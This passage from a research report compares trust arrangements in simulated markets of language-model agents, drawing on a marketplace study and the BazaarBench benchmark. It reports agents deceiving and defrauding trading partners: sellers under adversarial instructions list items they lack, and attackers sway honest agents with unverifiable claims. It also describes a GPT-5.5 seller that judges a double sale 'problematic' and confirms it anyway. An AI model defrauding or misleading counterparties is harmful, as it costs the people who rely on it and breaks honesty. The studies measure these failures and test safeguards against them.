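| Public reputation scores | 1,105 | −9% |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | 852 | −30% |
| Paying to punish others | 685 | −43% |

Each figure comes from a single run, so the small differences may be due to chance. In a later test, Ng and Shen replaced the simple cheats with agents that used a language model to do as much damage as possible. The first version of these attackers raised the honest agents' utility by 14%. Ng and Shen think the attackers accidentally made trading easier, but an unexpected change that large is a reason not to give much weight to the 7% shortfall of contracts.

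Mediation's lead is more convincing because it was large and CoopEval found a similar benefit. If both sides of a trade delegated to the mediator, neither could default. The agents used the mediator for 57.8% of trades, and none of the other trades ended in default. Since the planted agents always defaulted, the honest agents had evidently learned to trade directly only with reliable partners.

The mediator was free, which makes the result look better than it would have with a fee. Each honest agent was about 1.7 better off per round with the mediator than with messages alone, so a fee above that would have cancelled the benefit if nothing else had changed. The mediator's task was also easy, because the simulation recorded exactly which goods had changed hands and the goods could not be of poor quality. A mediator for the translation job would still need someone to judge the quality of the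 Spanish.

The most damaging of the six attacks on the mediated market reduced honest agents' utility by 13%. The attackers cited real trades and then made claims about the other party's motives that nobody could check. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367. A mediator can guarantee a trade only after both sides have agreed to it, so it cannot stop someone from talking them out of trading.

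The complaint system did badly even though its terms were reasonable. A victim paid 1 to file and received 3 if it won. If it lost, it forfeited the fee and paid a fine of 2, so filing was worthwhile if the chance of winning was above 0.6. The adjudicator decided from a public record of trades, so a real victim's chance should have been much higher. Ng and Shen report that the fee and the risk of a fine nevertheless deterred agents from filing, and few cheats faced a complaint.

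### Why the two studies disagree about contracts

In the marketplace, agents drew up 4,817 contracts. The other side rejected 723 and let 725 expire without a reply. Of the 3,330 that reached execution, agents breached 708, or 21.3%. Several differences between the studies may explain why contracts looked much better in CoopEval.

The studies' results probably differ mainly because they compared contracts with different alternatives. CoopEval compared them with a single encounter between strangers, in which almost everyone defected. The marketplace agents already had long relationships and remembered who had cheated them, so there was less cheating for contracts to prevent. CoopEval's repeated games are a closer comparison, and contracts had a smaller advantage there, at 80% against 59%.

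The penalties also differed. The models in CoopEval wrote payments to fit each game. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the other players did. The marketplace set a flat penalty of 6 for any breach. An agent that kept goods it owed might exchange them for others worth 3 a unit, so it could gain more than the penalty by breaching any contract for more than two units.

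Enforcement was also stricter in CoopEval, where the program adjusted the players' points automatically once they had accepted a contract. The marketplace program was meant to enforce delivery, but it evidently allowed breaches and charged for them afterwards. A charge doesn't deter an agent programmed to default every time, whereas a mediator can prevent the default. Ng and Shen's total does not separate breaches by the planted cheats from breaches by the other agents, so we cannot tell from it how often the penalty failed to deter an agent that responded to incentives.

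Contracts also took more work in the marketplace than in CoopEval, where a contract needed one vote and covered all of the players' dealings in the game. Marketplace agents could trade without a contract, and if they wanted one, they had to propose, review, sign and carry out a separate contract for each deal. Honest agents had little reason to accept a possible penalty to do what they would have done anyway. The ten-part job would avoid some of these problems, since one contract covers all ten parts and its payment for default is tied to the price of a part.

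Ng and Shen also blame the drop in utility under contracts on the low number of trades. Agents made 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 12,563 with messages alone. But utility fell by only 7%, so the trades under contracts were probably larger or more successful. Mediation produced the most utility with only 8,330 trades. The number of trades is therefore a poor measure of how well an arrangement works.

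The choice of model may also matter. DeepSeek-V3 is an older model that CoopEval did not include, and the weaker models in CoopEval had trouble with contracts. In an additional game where players only had to coordinate on the better of two stable outcomes, GPT-4o and Qwen did so under every arrangement except contracts.

Contracts had already helped simpler programs to cooperate. In 2022 Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell studied contracts between reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error from simulated rewards. Tewolde and colleagues cite a later version of this work as finding that some kinds of contract can rule out wasteful outcomes, although the gains may be very unequal. These agents also maximised their own rewards, so the study tested whether a contract could change their incentives rather than whether one of them was honest.

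### Leaving a bad partner

The second-placed arrangement in the marketplace let agents exit by cutting their links to neighbours that had cheated them and asking to connect with others. Agents could also see everyone's public reputation score. This arrangement produced 22% more utility than the scores alone. Knowing who had cheated seems to have been more useful when agents could act on it by leaving, but each version was run only once, so this is only suggestive.

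Ng and Shen based this condition on RepuNet, a 2025 system for groups of language-model agents. They report that cooperation in a public goods game rose from 19% to 85% when RepuNet's agents could cut links to defectors. RepuNet also tracked reputations, so the increase cannot be attributed to exit alone.

Leaving a supplier was easier in the marketplace than it would be for most buyers. Agents lost no setup costs when they left, other suppliers of the same goods were nearby, and no agent could take a new name.

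Neither study tested a schedule of rising or shrinking stakes. Each round of CoopEval's repeated games had the same payoffs. The marketplace agents could choose how much to trade and might have started small on their own, but Ng and Shen did not compare small first trades with large ones. The experiments with students are still the more direct evidence on starting small.

### Sellers whose instructions change

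*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market for second-hand goods in which the model and instructions behind an established trader can change. It measures how the same agents behave under different instructions, but does not compare arrangements.

Three simulated markets, one run on GPT-5.5, one on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and one on GPT-5.4-mini, each had 100 agents that bought, sold, negotiated and rated one another for 30 simulated days. The researchers then switched 20 of the 100 agents to a model they wanted to test and continued for another week. These agents kept their identities, goods and trading histories, so the other 80 could not tell from the record whether the model behind a name had changed. The integrity of a trading partner was therefore uncertain, although the money and goods were simulated.

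Wang and colleagues tested those three models as well as GPT-5.4 and GPT-OSS-120B. The ordinary instructions told agents to list only what they owned and to describe it truthfully. A second version added deadlines, such as three sales within five days. The adversarial version told agents to take money from other traders, for example by listing items they didn't have.

The table shows the share of a seller's agreed deals that the platform recorded as complete although the item was unavailable or in worse condition than the seller had claimed.

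| Model behind the seller | Ordinary instructions | Adversarial instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

Even with ordinary instructions, about one sale in seven was bad. Sellers rarely overstated an item's condition in this setting, so most of these sales probably involved items they no longer had. All five models tried to promise one item to several buyers. A GPT-5.5 seller wrote in its reasoning that a possible double sale of its tablet was "problematic", and then confirmed both sales. The platform did not reserve items automatically, so this looks more like carelessness than a plan to cheat.

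Carelessness on this scale would matter in the ten-part job. If an honest seller failed 15.4% of the time and the buyer then lost its money, the break-even probability for full prepayment would rise from 0.6 to 0.71. That is just above the top of the buyer's range of 0.4 to 0.7, so the buyer should refuse to prepay in full. A translation agent may be more or less reliable than an agent selling used tablets.

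The results also show how much a buyer can learn from one good sale. Suppose the buyer starts with a 0.55 probability that a seller has ordinary rather than adversarial instructions. At the average rates for the five models, one good sale raises this to 0.61. It rises to 0.70 if the seller runs on GPT-5.4, but only to 0.56 with GPT-5.5, which behaved almost as well under adversarial instructions as under ordinary ones. For a buyer that can verify which model a seller runs on, knowing the model may be more informative than a short record.

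With deadlines, the overall rate of bad sales was 13.8%, slightly lower than with ordinary instructions, but attempts to promise an item twice rose from 71 to 107. Part of the increase came from agents agreeing more deals (1,921, up from 1,457). A principal that sets tight targets can still make its agent break more promises without asking it to.

### What a reliable inspection would have caught

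Buyers in BazaarBench could inspect an item when they met the seller, but the inspection was unreliable because it returned a quality value stored with the listing, which nearly always matched the seller's claim. Wang and colleagues therefore recalculated the results as if every inspection had revealed the truth and every buyer had refused bad items. The next table uses these recalculated results and gives changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

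| Measure | Ordinary instructions | Change with deadlines | Change with adversarial instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed deals completed | 70.4% | +1.6 (−1.1 to 4.0) | −14.1 (−17.4 to −10.8) |
| Tested agents' completed purchases in which the seller had misdescribed the item, listed it without owning it or promised it twice | 13.5% | +5.6 (1.5 to 9.9) | −0.3 (−3.6 to 3.0) |
| Agreed sales completed with an overstated item or one the seller never had | 0% | 0 (0 to 0) | +1.1 (0.5 to 1.8) |

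The intervals are probably too narrow, because they reflect differences among the 20 tested agents in each market, but the researchers ran each combination of market, model and instructions only once. The rise in faulty purchases under deadlines is the least certain result. It did not appear in the GPT-5.5 market, and it fell just short of the usual significance level after correction for eight comparisons (p = 0.06).

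Reliable inspection would have removed most of the reward for cheating. In the recorded results, adversarial instructions raised a tested agent's average weekly earnings from $20 to $33. When earnings were recalculated assuming reliable inspection, they rose only from $17.65 to $18.18. Of the 370 bad sales under adversarial instructions, 356 would have failed inspection.

This assumes that buyers would act on what they saw, and a little evidence supports that. In 38 deals under adversarial instructions, the inspection showed lower quality than the seller had claimed. The buyers cancelled 31 of these deals and completed six.

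The recalculation also assumes that sellers would not change their behaviour, but a cheat that kept losing sales to inspections would look for a way around them. The 14 bad sales that remained were all shipments, which had no inspection step, so a seller could insist on shipping. The buyer would then need an escrow that held the payment until the buyer had opened the parcel.
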